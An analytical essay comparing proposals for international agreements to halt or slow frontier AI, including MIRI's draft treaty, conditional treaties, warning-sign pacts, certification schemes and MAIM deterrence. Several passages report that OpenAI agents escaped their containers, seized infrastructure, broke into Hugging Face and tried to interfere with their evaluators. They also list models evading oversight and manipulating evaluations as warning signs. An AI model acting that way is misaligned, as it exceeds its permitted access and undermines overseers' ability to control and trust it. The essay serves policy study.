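Both texts prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Several models that anyone can already download were trained with more than that. The MIRI team estimates 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The team set the limit low partly because improving methods keep producing more capable models from the same amount of computation. Governments cannot recall models that people have downloaded, so a lower ceiling of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP applies to further training of existing models.

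Developers may train models using between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP under supervision. They must submit their code, data and an estimate of the computation before they start, and they may use only techniques on an approved list. Monitors can ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if its abilities worry them. Smaller runs need no permission. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

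To make these limits verifiable, parties must move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Owners may keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, about as much as a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. The 16-chip threshold is based on how long a hidden cluster would need to break the rules. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A cluster of 10,000 would pass the higher limit in a little over a day.

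Inspectors would then have to tell training apart from inference, the running of a finished model to answer questions or do work. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run one, so slow connections between groups of chips could hamper training while still allowing inference. If the technical body cannot verify what a facility is doing, the facility's chips have to be switched off. Military and intelligence sites could get less intrusive inspections.

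The team acknowledges that these numbers are guesses. In an August 2025 talk, Scher gave the cluster limit as eight H100-equivalents, but the draft published three months later set it at 16.

The numbers also depend on a ban on research, because research reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. The MIRI team cites an estimate that this computation falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, work that takes 16 chips today would take about five after a year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would end up looking for individual computers, which the team considers perhaps impossible and certainly undesirable. A MIRI analysis published in December 2025 suggests that the computation needed to match an existing ability might fall faster, by a factor of sixty in a year. At that rate, a quarter of one chip would do the work of 16 after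 a year.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training models across scattered sites. Research for a particular purpose, such as drug discovery, stays legal. Each party must pass laws to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The team estimates that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to building the most advanced models, so it thinks governments could track a significant fraction of them. The Yudkowsky and Soares text goes further and restricts research into any approach to AI beyond machine learning. Scher called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

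### What outsiders could still do

Soon after the draft appeared, MIRI published a post on the objection that some countries would continue dangerous AI development. It concedes that a single reckless project could undo everyone else's restraint, and that a partial halt slows the most careful developers and lets reckless ones get ahead.

Outsiders would do damage even if none of them ever built a superintelligence, because members would have to pay to watch them. The cost would weigh most on small states with small intelligence services, which are also the states most likely to hesitate about joining. The burden would be heaviest early on, when there are many countries to watch and few members to share the work.

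A member could also cheat by moving its forbidden research to a laboratory in a non-member state, and other members might suspect this even when it was not happening. Researchers could also move on their own, and because so few people can advance frontier AI, a handful of them might greatly strengthen a foreign project. They might find better training methods or design better chips, which would reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. MIRI thinks that a state with little computing power would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage this way. That estimate depends on slow progress in training methods, so the sixtyfold figure, published a month later, makes it somewhat less plausible.

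Companies would also lobby their governments to stay out of the treaty, because firms outside the coalition would pay nothing for inspections and could win business by selling more capable products. MIRI expects that reluctance to spread from country to country. If an outside project seemed close to success, members with their own chips might doubt that anyone could stop it and abandon the treaty to join the race.

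### Chips for members only

The coalition would contain outsiders mainly by denying them the hardware. Under the draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties may not sell such chips, or the machines for making them, to a non-party unless the technical body, which refuses by default, makes an exception.

Parties also need the technical body's authorisation to sell a non-party any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. Ordinary phones, laptops and servers use such chips, so much of a non-party's electronics industry could depend on the coalition's approval. It is unclear from the draft whether the rule would cover finished phones.

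The coalition would have this power because few companies control the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for etching them. Three Korean and American firms dominate the specialized memory the chips use. Most of the existing hardware is also in the two founding states. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. Outsiders would struggle to replace the chips they already own as those wore out or became obsolete.

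This plan fails without China, which is building its own chip industry. It also needs much tighter controls than today's. The MIRI team estimates that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls, and 100,000 H100s could exceed the draft's training limit in under three hours. The team proposes monitoring every new chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared facility. Taiwan would need a special arrangement. It accepts international inspections of its nuclear facilities although it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the team suggests a similar arrangement for the AI treaty.

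Outsiders could still rent computing power inside the coalition, where monitors would check how they used it. The team mentions cutting off this access as a further step. MIRI's post adds penalties that do not depend on chips, such as import bans on AI services from non-members, restrictions on raw materials and broader trade measures. An import ban would also help with the lobbying problem, because firms inside the coalition would no longer lose customers at home to foreign rivals with lower standards, though they could still lose customers in the outsiders' own markets.

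Members would get benefits that outsiders could not. They could buy and keep chips and run permitted AI on them, and a country with few chips could use the coalition's clusters for socially useful work. Wealthier members would give poorer ones technical help and cover part of their costs. Since the United States and China would pay the regular budget and do most of the early monitoring, much of the expensive work would already be done when a small state joined later. MIRI thinks this would be enough to attract most countries with many advanced chips, because they depend heavily on trade with the United States or China.

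The draft controls members' access to chip factories more tightly than their access to chips. Chips last a few years, but a factory could supply a country for many years after the country left the treaty, so selling chipmaking equipment requires the Council's consent, even when the buyer is a member. The Council can also cap total chip production to prevent stockpiling.

### Rules that follow researchers abroad

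Export controls cannot stop an engineer from moving to another country, so the draft would bar parties from assisting prohibited research in any way, including through funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, each of the three states would be responsible under the draft for stopping its part.

MIRI's post says these duties follow people and companies wherever they go. Researchers who moved to a non-party state to continue forbidden work would risk arrest, and governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from visiting such states. The draft is less explicit. It obliges each party to prevent forbidden research by anyone "within its jurisdiction", so a state would probably have to pass laws covering its citizens overseas before it could prosecute them. Even then, it would have to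 wait for them to come home or travel somewhere that would hand them over.

The coalition would also offer former AI developers paid work in safer fields, which would give them a reason to stay and make it more expensive for a foreign project to recruit them. The precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful research. The draft offers asylum to people who report secret projects, including those who work for governments outside the treaty, and to their families.

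### From sanctions to force

If denial fails and a state or company is credibly moving towards superintelligence, the draft allows a party to take Protective Actions. MIRI describes an escalation from sanctions to cyber operations, and then to seizing or disabling the hardware. Except in emergencies, a party should first try trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A party that uses force must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must limit harm to civilians where practical and may not annex territory or use the operation to change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

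The article covers the training of models that are not superintelligent, because the draft treats any unauthorised training beyond its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. A country that stayed out of the treaty and trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in 2024, would therefore be covered. The response would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the party that wants to act first decides whether it is. The Council reviews the action afterwards by consensus, so if the United States bombed a data centre, the Council could not condemn the strike without American agreement.

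The promise not to retaliate binds only the parties, and a state that never joined keeps its right not to be attacked. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the grounds that the speed of the threat may require acting first. But Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not obviously an armed attack. A possible reply is that leaders who believed a project would kill their citizens would act regardless of the Charter, and that written conditions would at least restrain them.

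Yudkowsky and Soares say more bluntly that members may have to use military force if a state presses ahead with dangerous AI development despite international pressure, and that saving the human race would justify even a war if that state chose to escalate. They want the coalition to state this clearly in advance so that nobody miscalculates. They expect that even a leader who did not believe in the danger would not want to test an alliance of powers that did.

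MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) is less confident that threats would be enough. It expects some governments and companies to be undeterred by any threat because of the promise of unlimited wealth and power, and concludes that the coalition must make them unable to build superintelligence. It compares the coalition to the Allies in the Second World War, when Churchill sided with a Soviet regime he detested because Hitler was worse. The essay acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since AI is not an external enemy like a hostile state and the danger is less clear. Another difference is that Britain joined forces with the Soviet Union after years of war with Germany, while MIRI's coalition has to form before any attack.

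The plan also assumes that the superpowers go first. In a related proposal, which eva b presented on the discussion site LessWrong, middle powers would instead form a coalition and use trade restrictions to press everyone else, including the superpowers, to accept verification rules like MIRI's.

### Leaving the agreement

A party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording common in arms control treaties. It must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, either send its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places abroad that the Council approves or destroy them under supervision. After leaving, it becomes a non-party, with no right to buy chips, and remains exposed to Protective Actions.

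Requiring a country to surrender its hardware matters much more than the length of the notice. A country that kept 100,000 H100s could run 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's limit, in about twelve days. If it surrendered its clusters, it would have to rebuild them first, and the coalition would control most of the supply of chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such requirement, and the MIRI team says it could not readily find a historical precedent for one.

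But a government that had decided to race would have little reason to comply, and the team admits that it is hard to make barriers to withdrawal work. It suggests stronger ones that the draft leaves out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or key data centres in third countries that could seize them. Under the current draft, if the United States or China left, only the other would be strong enough to make it hand over its chips.

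A harsher treaty would shut down the chip industry and destroy existing chips. The MIRI team estimates that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough to threaten anyone. The team chose to keep chips under monitoring so that people could keep using today's AI, even though this makes the breakout time much shorter.

### What the team admits it would cost

The MIRI team says that its agreement would mean giving up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. It also acknowledges that a state could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers to tighten control over its citizens.

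The team replies that the alternative is worse. On the present path, it argues, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and if the company manages to control it, perhaps one to ten people will hold unrivalled power. It adds that governments already conduct extensive surveillance, inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research, and it suggests limiting the new powers to narrow purposes and having several countries oversee them. This is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is fifty years away would see a surveillance system introduced now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The Chinese government would also help run the system, and its inspectors might interview American researchers.

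The halt could last for decades. The team argues that nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, so governments should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if they can. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough. The team's suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a research field with years of success at solving safety problems and a single AI project under global monitoring. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the world has managed nuclear weapons for eighty years, and think that waiting another eighty years before building superintelligence might well be enough.

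Critics reply that AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves, so a short pause once AI is more capable would be more productive than a long one now. The MIRI team thinks this might work but calls it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones might be too dangerous to trust with it. Relaxing the draft treaty requires both the United States and China to agree, which the team values as protection against short-term pressure. But a country that expected to lose the race once it resumed could also use this rule to keep the halt in place.

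The team concedes that the United States would give up its lead. People disagree about how much the lead is worth mostly because they disagree about how hard a superintelligence would be to control. The team thinks the lead is worth little, since six months is a short time to solve a problem that may take decades, and a superintelligence that nobody can control is no use to the country that owns it. Americans who think their companies probably can control one will not be convinced, and will see the agreement as giving their main rival a veto over American AI.

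### Starting without the political will

The draft states that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Scher gave one reason in his talk, comparing AI with the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion. The comparison is rough because it sets a market's sales against a company's share value, but governments would clearly be asking investors to give up far more.

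MIRI's *Summary* (2026) answers that the political will for a policy often appears suddenly, perhaps after a near miss or a surge of public support. In the meantime, it proposes building up to an agreement in stages and describes one possible path. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and notify each other of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them before concluding the full agreement and pressing the remaining countries to join.

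The plan's early steps are plausible because they require little sacrifice, but they restrain nobody. The ban on large training runs and the denial of chips to outsiders take effect only in the fourth of six stages, and other countries could go on buying chips until then.

Miotti points to a bill that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, which would prohibit superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to champion an international ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced similar legislation in the United States. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs 2026) reports that in November, after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said the two had agreed to "some joint guardrails" for AI. These are still only bills and remarks, and Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, sees little hope for now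 that the two countries will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He makes this assessment in a *Foreign Affairs* article that appeared in Greek as *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("How to slow the AI race") (Trager 2026).

A near miss might produce the political will for a treaty, but by then the models involved would already exist. According to Trager's article, in spring 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the software containers meant to isolate them, took over part of the company's infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models, without any human telling them to. The MIRI draft concentrates on training because, when its authors wrote it, they did not think that running existing models was obviously dangerous. They warned that controls on running models would be more invasive.

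## Narrower agreements that ask less of each state

MIRI's draft treaty asks governments to give up much of their frontier AI industry at once, and MIRI concedes that governments are not yet willing. Other writers start from what states might sign. They would let most AI development continue and ask states to accept audits, to agree in advance on when to stop, or to trade AI only with countries that regulate it properly. They expect a modest agreement with many members to reduce the danger more than a strict one that nobody joins.

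### A halt that waits for evidence

In late 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" in TIME. Its members, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The proposal builds on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists had recommended that year. These are promises that take effect only when tests find a specified dangerous ability.

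The Observatory thought it would be hard to win support for a global pause while human-level AI might be far off. It also thought that one breakthrough could lead to human-level AI within a few months of training, so governments would need the rules in place before anyone knew they were necessary.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out a more detailed plan. A compute threshold would determine which models need scrutiny. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would then examine each of these models at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors could check whether the developer protects the model from theft and manages risk properly, and whether its staff take safety seriously. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would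 have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

They leave the threshold to the institutes. Earlier proposals range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the institutes would need to constantly revise whatever number they chose as training methods improved.

Some rival drafts would let a joint international laboratory train models that no one else may train. Scholefield and colleagues make no such exception.

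The test that triggers the halt is the harder problem. The Observatory suggested in TIME that a laboratory could continue with general-purpose AI if it showed that the yearly risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002%, a figure taken from nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from decades of operating records and the failure rates of its parts, but nobody has comparable data on AI systems escaping control. Scholefield and colleagues themselves report that small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score, and that the UK's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

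The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge probably cannot help anyone build a weapon, but a model that passes might not be able to either. He would design tests around the evidence that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a bioweapon. Such a trial would be far more convincing than a knowledge test, but a government might not have time to wait for the results.

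The treaty's provisions are ambiguous about what happens when an institute is unsure of a model's risk. Institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but states must pause development only when institutes determine that it does. With tests this immature, an institute will often be unable to reach either conclusion. If uncertainty requires a pause, the treaty is close to a ban on large models, but if training can continue, a developer can avoid a pause by keeping the evidence unclear.

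An institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so the other institutes would have to accept its results. China would have to rely on an American agency to assess OpenAI, and the United States on a Chinese agency to assess DeepSeek. The Observatory responds that the institutes are public bodies and therefore independent of the mostly private laboratories. That is true, but they are not independent of governments that may want their own laboratories to win.

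A state that did not join would lose nothing directly. Scholefield and colleagues regard trade measures and shared benefits as the most promising incentives for joining, but their list of provisions includes neither. The Observatory argues that once the most powerful states have joined, it will be in their interest to make sure that nobody builds uncontrollable AI elsewhere. The treaty requires tracking of chip sales, which would give them some information, but it does not say what they may do about a state that refuses to join.

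### Agreed warning signs and agreed brakes

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks an agreement on catastrophe alone would be enough to begin with. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship or military AI, but neither gains if an AI system replicates itself, evades oversight or helps someone cause a biological disaster.

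Under this pact the two governments would not negotiate how fast AI may advance. They would agree on a list of warning signs and on which steps of development slow down or stop when the signs appear. The proposed signs include:

- rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems do on their own
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
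- unusual increases in computing power
- working practices that leave people less able to see what autonomous systems are doing

The brake would apply when these signs showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. Wagman argues that if states wait until a model can evade control, they may intervene too late.

Several of these signs concern how a laboratory works, so they can appear before any model fails a safety test. A rise in computing power might even be visible from outside. But some signs had arguably appeared before Wagman published the article. Wagman mentions the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and says they tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. AI was also taking over more research tasks with each new generation of models. The parties would therefore have to start with the brake partly on or set the trigger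 above the present level, and Wagman gives no numbers for either.

Wagman thinks verification could build partly on a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could tell a government what its own laboratories were doing, but they would not tell Beijing whether a second American laboratory was continuing its work in secret. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Cheating has to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying becomes the better strategy.

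In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, November 2026), Martin and Kelly argue that it is possible to constrain frontier AI in ways that allow for verification, reporting and independent audits. Their model covers development and also deployment, which a restriction on training would miss.

### Prepare first, slow down only past a threshold

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends deciding later whether to slow AI development but building the means to do so now. Its August 2026 report responds to an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI research. The think tank found good evidence that AI companies are quickly automating their research, but much weaker evidence on how much this will speed up progress or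 how dangerous it will be.

Under the report's version of pacing, experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would then give it incentives to move staff and computing power away from the risky research. The company could use those resources to spread existing AI more widely, make its models safer, or strengthen defences such as cybersecurity. The report gives examples of possible thresholds without endorsing any. One is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption standard, and another is a misalignment incident causing more than a set amount of harm.

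At this stage, states make no commitments to each other. The report makes 23 recommendations, most of them for American institutions. They include a public-private consortium to develop verification technology, a data centre designed so that outsiders can fully verify its activity, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the safety institutes. In talks with China, the United States would work on common guidelines for managing the risks of rapid progress and discuss which verification tools each side would use. Other countries with AI institutes would harmonise their guidelines and methods.

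Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter account by the report's own team, say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and they worry especially that governments would regulate badly. They therefore chose measures that would have few drawbacks or be useful anyway if the danger turned out to be small. They argue that the kind of pacing they prefer would be impossible without advance preparation.

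This is the easiest of these proposals to accept because a government can adopt nearly all of it alone, but it is the furthest from a treaty. The report also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead, which it estimates at about eight months and describes as a source of time and bargaining power. China might reasonably see this as a plan to freeze the race once the United States is further ahead. Chinese officials reacted in much the same way to Amodei's call for pacing, which he also paired with export controls, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*.

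### Certifying states and closing markets to the rest

None of these designs has much effect on a state that does not join. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) centres its design on such states. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, leaving national regulators to oversee companies. The organization's auditors would check whether a country had written the agreed minimum standards into law and whether its regulators could enforce them.

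Members would then pass laws banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and laws banning exports of chips, models and other AI inputs to those countries. A government that did not care about AI safety would still have a reason to join, because its companies would want customers and hardware.

Aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, but cannot ground an airline. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessment against the same standards and can bar a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. Shipping has a similar system, in which ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short.

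Each member of a treaty would normally rather let others punish outsiders. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only states whose laws restrict AI trade with uncertified states. Suppose Brazil and Canada hold certificates and a third country does not. If Brazil kept buying AI services from the third country, it would lose its own certificate, and Canada would have to stop trading AI with Brazil as well. Members would then have to make an effort to avoid enforcing the rules. But if a few large markets left, the others might drop the requirement one after another, and the arrangement might not survive.

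The standards could require licences for models trained with more than, for example, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Operators of licensed data centres would have to report customers who were training frontier models. These example thresholds leave a gap, because a centre with exactly 1,000 H100s would need no licence, yet at peak speed it could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under two weeks. The developer would still be breaking the law by training without a licence, but the operator would have no duty to report it. Trager and colleagues note that regulators would also have to watch for developers who split a run between several small sites.

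Leaving company inspections to national regulators protects trade secrets. States are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology, and governments with leading AI companies would fear that an international AI organisation could be used the same way. Small states that could not afford a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf.

The scheme covers only civilian AI and exempts systems that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues argue that private companies lead the field, that serious risks will probably appear in the private sector first, and that military arms control would take longer. They hope that civilian rules will be a testing ground for military ones. But a government could keep a dangerous project going by moving it into the defence ministry,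 without losing its certificate.

### What later proposals added

In a December 2026 article, Trager returned to the idea, with the FATF as the main model. The FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration, so no parliament had to ratify a treaty. It assesses countries' laws and regulators and puts those that fail on grey or black lists. Banks that mishandle high-risk customers risk billions of dollars in fines and the loss of the relationships they need to clear dollar payments, so many stop dealing with listed countries. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and around 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. These figures are evidence that states adopt the rules, but they don't measure how much money laundering the rules have stopped.

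Trager thinks governments could set up a similar body for AI within months. Its members might have to ban deploying models that pose severe biological risks, require outside safety evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision that can stop the process. The body could change its standards quickly, as the FATF did within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Much of the pressure on outsiders would come from a few exporters, which could withhold lithography machines (the Netherlands), optical equipment (Germany), memory (South Korea) and chipmaking materials (Japan and Taiwan).

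Trager says that checking whether a state has adopted a standard would be easy, because laws are public and no inspectors would be needed. But a statute shows only what a company is supposed to do. The FATF learned to assess how well countries carry out their laws as well as the laws themselves, and an AI body would have to do the same. Trager suggests that the AI body could use data from the firms that supply computing power and information that leading developers agree to share.

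Others would apply the same pressure to companies. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, under which countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union would open their combined markets only to developers that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. The United States and China would not have to sign, but the plan would not restrain a laboratory that trains a dangerous model and never sells it.

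Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* (2026) argues that aviation is a better model for AI than nuclear weapons because its rules helped a global industry grow. It reports that when American air traffic data recently failed, more than 3,500 planes landed safely over four hours because controllers had standing procedures for clearing the sky. Wagman's pact would in effect write such procedures for AI. But pilots all want to land, while a developer who has to stop may lose a lot of money and the race against its competitors.

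Market pressure is harder to apply to AI than to aviation. An aircraft has to land at an airport that some state controls, but anyone can download an open-weight model, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software would be harder to control than physical goods. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* (2026) says that Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Brussels Times reports that American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from around 70% to nearly 30% in a year. If China did not join, members would have to give up products that their own companies use every day.

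China already faces export controls on advanced chips, so an embargo would be a weaker threat to it than to, say, Brazil. In July 2026 it also founded its own club, the World AI Cooperation Organization. If that body began to issue standards, governments could choose whichever certificate had the looser requirements.

The most serious limit of the airline model is that an uncertified airline endangers mainly its passengers, while an AI system that escapes control could harm countries that never bought anything from its maker. Refusing to trade with the maker's country protects no one from such a system unless the loss of trade changes that country's policy or the loss of chips stops the project. Export bans on chips and chipmaking tools therefore matter far more for catastrophic risk than import bans.

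### Would a light agreement permit the dangerous step?

The best argument for conditional agreements is that governments can sign them without first agreeing about the danger. The Institute for Progress suggests that concrete thresholds might allow such compromises. A government that expects automated research to produce only steady progress gives up little by promising to slow down if progress explodes, and a government that fears an explosion gets the safeguard it wants. A ban would constrain the sceptical government from the first day.

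But this government's incentives change when the threshold is reached. It promised to stop in a situation it did not expect, and now it is close to an enormous prize and can question the test result. The less it expected to give up by signing, the less prepared it may be to keep its word.

Until its trigger is met, a conditional agreement allows much of what a ban forbids. States could go on buying chips, improving training methods and building larger models, so a state that broke its promise once the trigger was met would have a short breakout time. The Institute for Progress accepts that its form of pacing might allow much faster progress than today's. That is enough reason to reject the approach for anyone who thinks, like the MIRI team, that nobody can predict which training run will be the fatal one.

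How early the trigger has to be depends on how slowly governments act. If ability doubles every *d* months and it takes *L* months to get from the first warning to an actual stop, ability will grow in the meantime by a factor of

2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>.

The length of software tasks that models can complete doubles about every seven months, according to a figure cited by the Institute for Progress. If governments took a year to detect the warning, argue about it and act, models would by then be completing tasks more than three times as long. If automated research cut the doubling time to four months, the tasks would be eight times as long. The trigger would have to be set that far below the dangerous level, where it would seem premature to the people it stopped.

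Three proposals partly address the risk that an agreement triggered by a warning takes effect too late. Wagman would move the trigger earlier by watching for signs that the danger is approaching. Scholefield and colleagues would have institutes test models during training and require companies to report incidents, partly because they expect the public to support restrictions only after seeing concrete harm. The Institute for Progress would shorten the delay by building verification tools in advance. Under all three proposals, a government that disputes the warning can still delay.

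The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that politics defeats a conditional slowdown, because Washington would not accept a freeze without confirming that Beijing was honouring it, and Beijing would not pause while American companies were ahead. The Institute for Progress concedes part of this in a footnote, noting that each side may have an incentive to claim falsely that it is managing the risks. It replies, as Wagman does, that the parties need evidence more than trust. That seems right about cheating, but evidence about a rival's data centres would not persuade a country that is behind to accept a freeze that keeps it there.

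Certification does not depend on a single decision, because its duties are small and apply all the time. But it is still hard to enforce against a powerful country. Members lose little by listing a small country as noncompliant. If the United States fell short in an audit, they would have to cut themselves off from many of the models and chips they depend on, so they would probably find reasons to pass it.

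Trager presents a standards body as something governments could have soon and build stricter measures on later. He does not claim that it would close every gap. Advocates of a ban might support it as a first step, since a stricter treaty would also need competent national regulators and exporters willing to withhold chips. The body would hurt their cause only if governments treated it as sufficient.

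| Design | Obligation | Trigger | Checker | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Audit large models and pause unsafe ones | Compute threshold for audits; unacceptable risk for a pause | National AI safety institutes and accredited auditors | No set penalty |
| Warning-sign pact (Wagman) | Slow or stop specified development steps | Agreed signs that danger is outpacing safeguards | Evaluators inside companies, plus some means of detecting cheating between states | Centres on the United States and China |
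| Prepare first (Institute for Progress) | Build verification tools and common guidelines now; shift resources from risky research later | Thresholds still to be set | National agencies, using the new tools | Tighter US chip controls, mainly against China |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Regulate civilian AI to a common standard and restrict AI trade with uncertified states | None; duties apply continuously | International body audits governments; national regulators check companies | Loss of AI markets and inputs |

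## Deterrence or a maintained lead instead of a treaty

Most of the proposals so far depend on governments keeping promises to each other. Two groups of writers doubt that such promises would hold back the United States and China. One group expects the two countries to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close to superintelligence. The other wants the United States to refuse limits and stay ahead. Both positions conflict with a treaty, and they also conflict with each other, because the first group expects rivals to attack any lead large enough to satisfy the second.

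### Holding rivals back with the threat of sabotage

The deterrence position comes mainly from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Like Shulman and Armstrong, they argue that the first superintelligence would endanger every other state, whether its builder controlled it or not. The builder's rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a state that expects this has much less reason to start.

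"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. But nuclear powers threaten to strike back after an attack, whereas under MAIM rivals act to stop an AI project before it succeeds.

The threats form an escalation ladder. A rival might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with a mild measure gives the builder a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether it was enough. Secrecy would be only a partial defence, since insiders could betray a hidden project, hackers could break into it, and rivals could sabotage it during its long construction.

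Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not require states to join an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it is enough for states to "collectively recognize their strategic situation". MAIM therefore covers the states that treaties handle worst, those that never join, because other states can threaten to sabotage their AI projects without their consent. The least cautious state can ruin an agreed halt, but under MAIM the most worried state can stop a project by itself if it has the means. That state could also attack a harmless data centre by mistake.

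Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to reduce that risk by telling each other which projects they would find threatening, building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people, and accepting some transparency and inspection.

### Seeing the project and knowing where the line is

For the threat of sabotage to work, rivals must be able to see and reach the project, agree on what would provoke an attack, and convince the project's owners that they would carry one out. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (April 2025), David Abecassis examined seven such conditions and found the plan weakest on its red line, the act that would trigger sabotage.

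Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. He expects an intelligence explosion to begin this way and to take months, which he thinks would give rivals time to detect and disrupt it.

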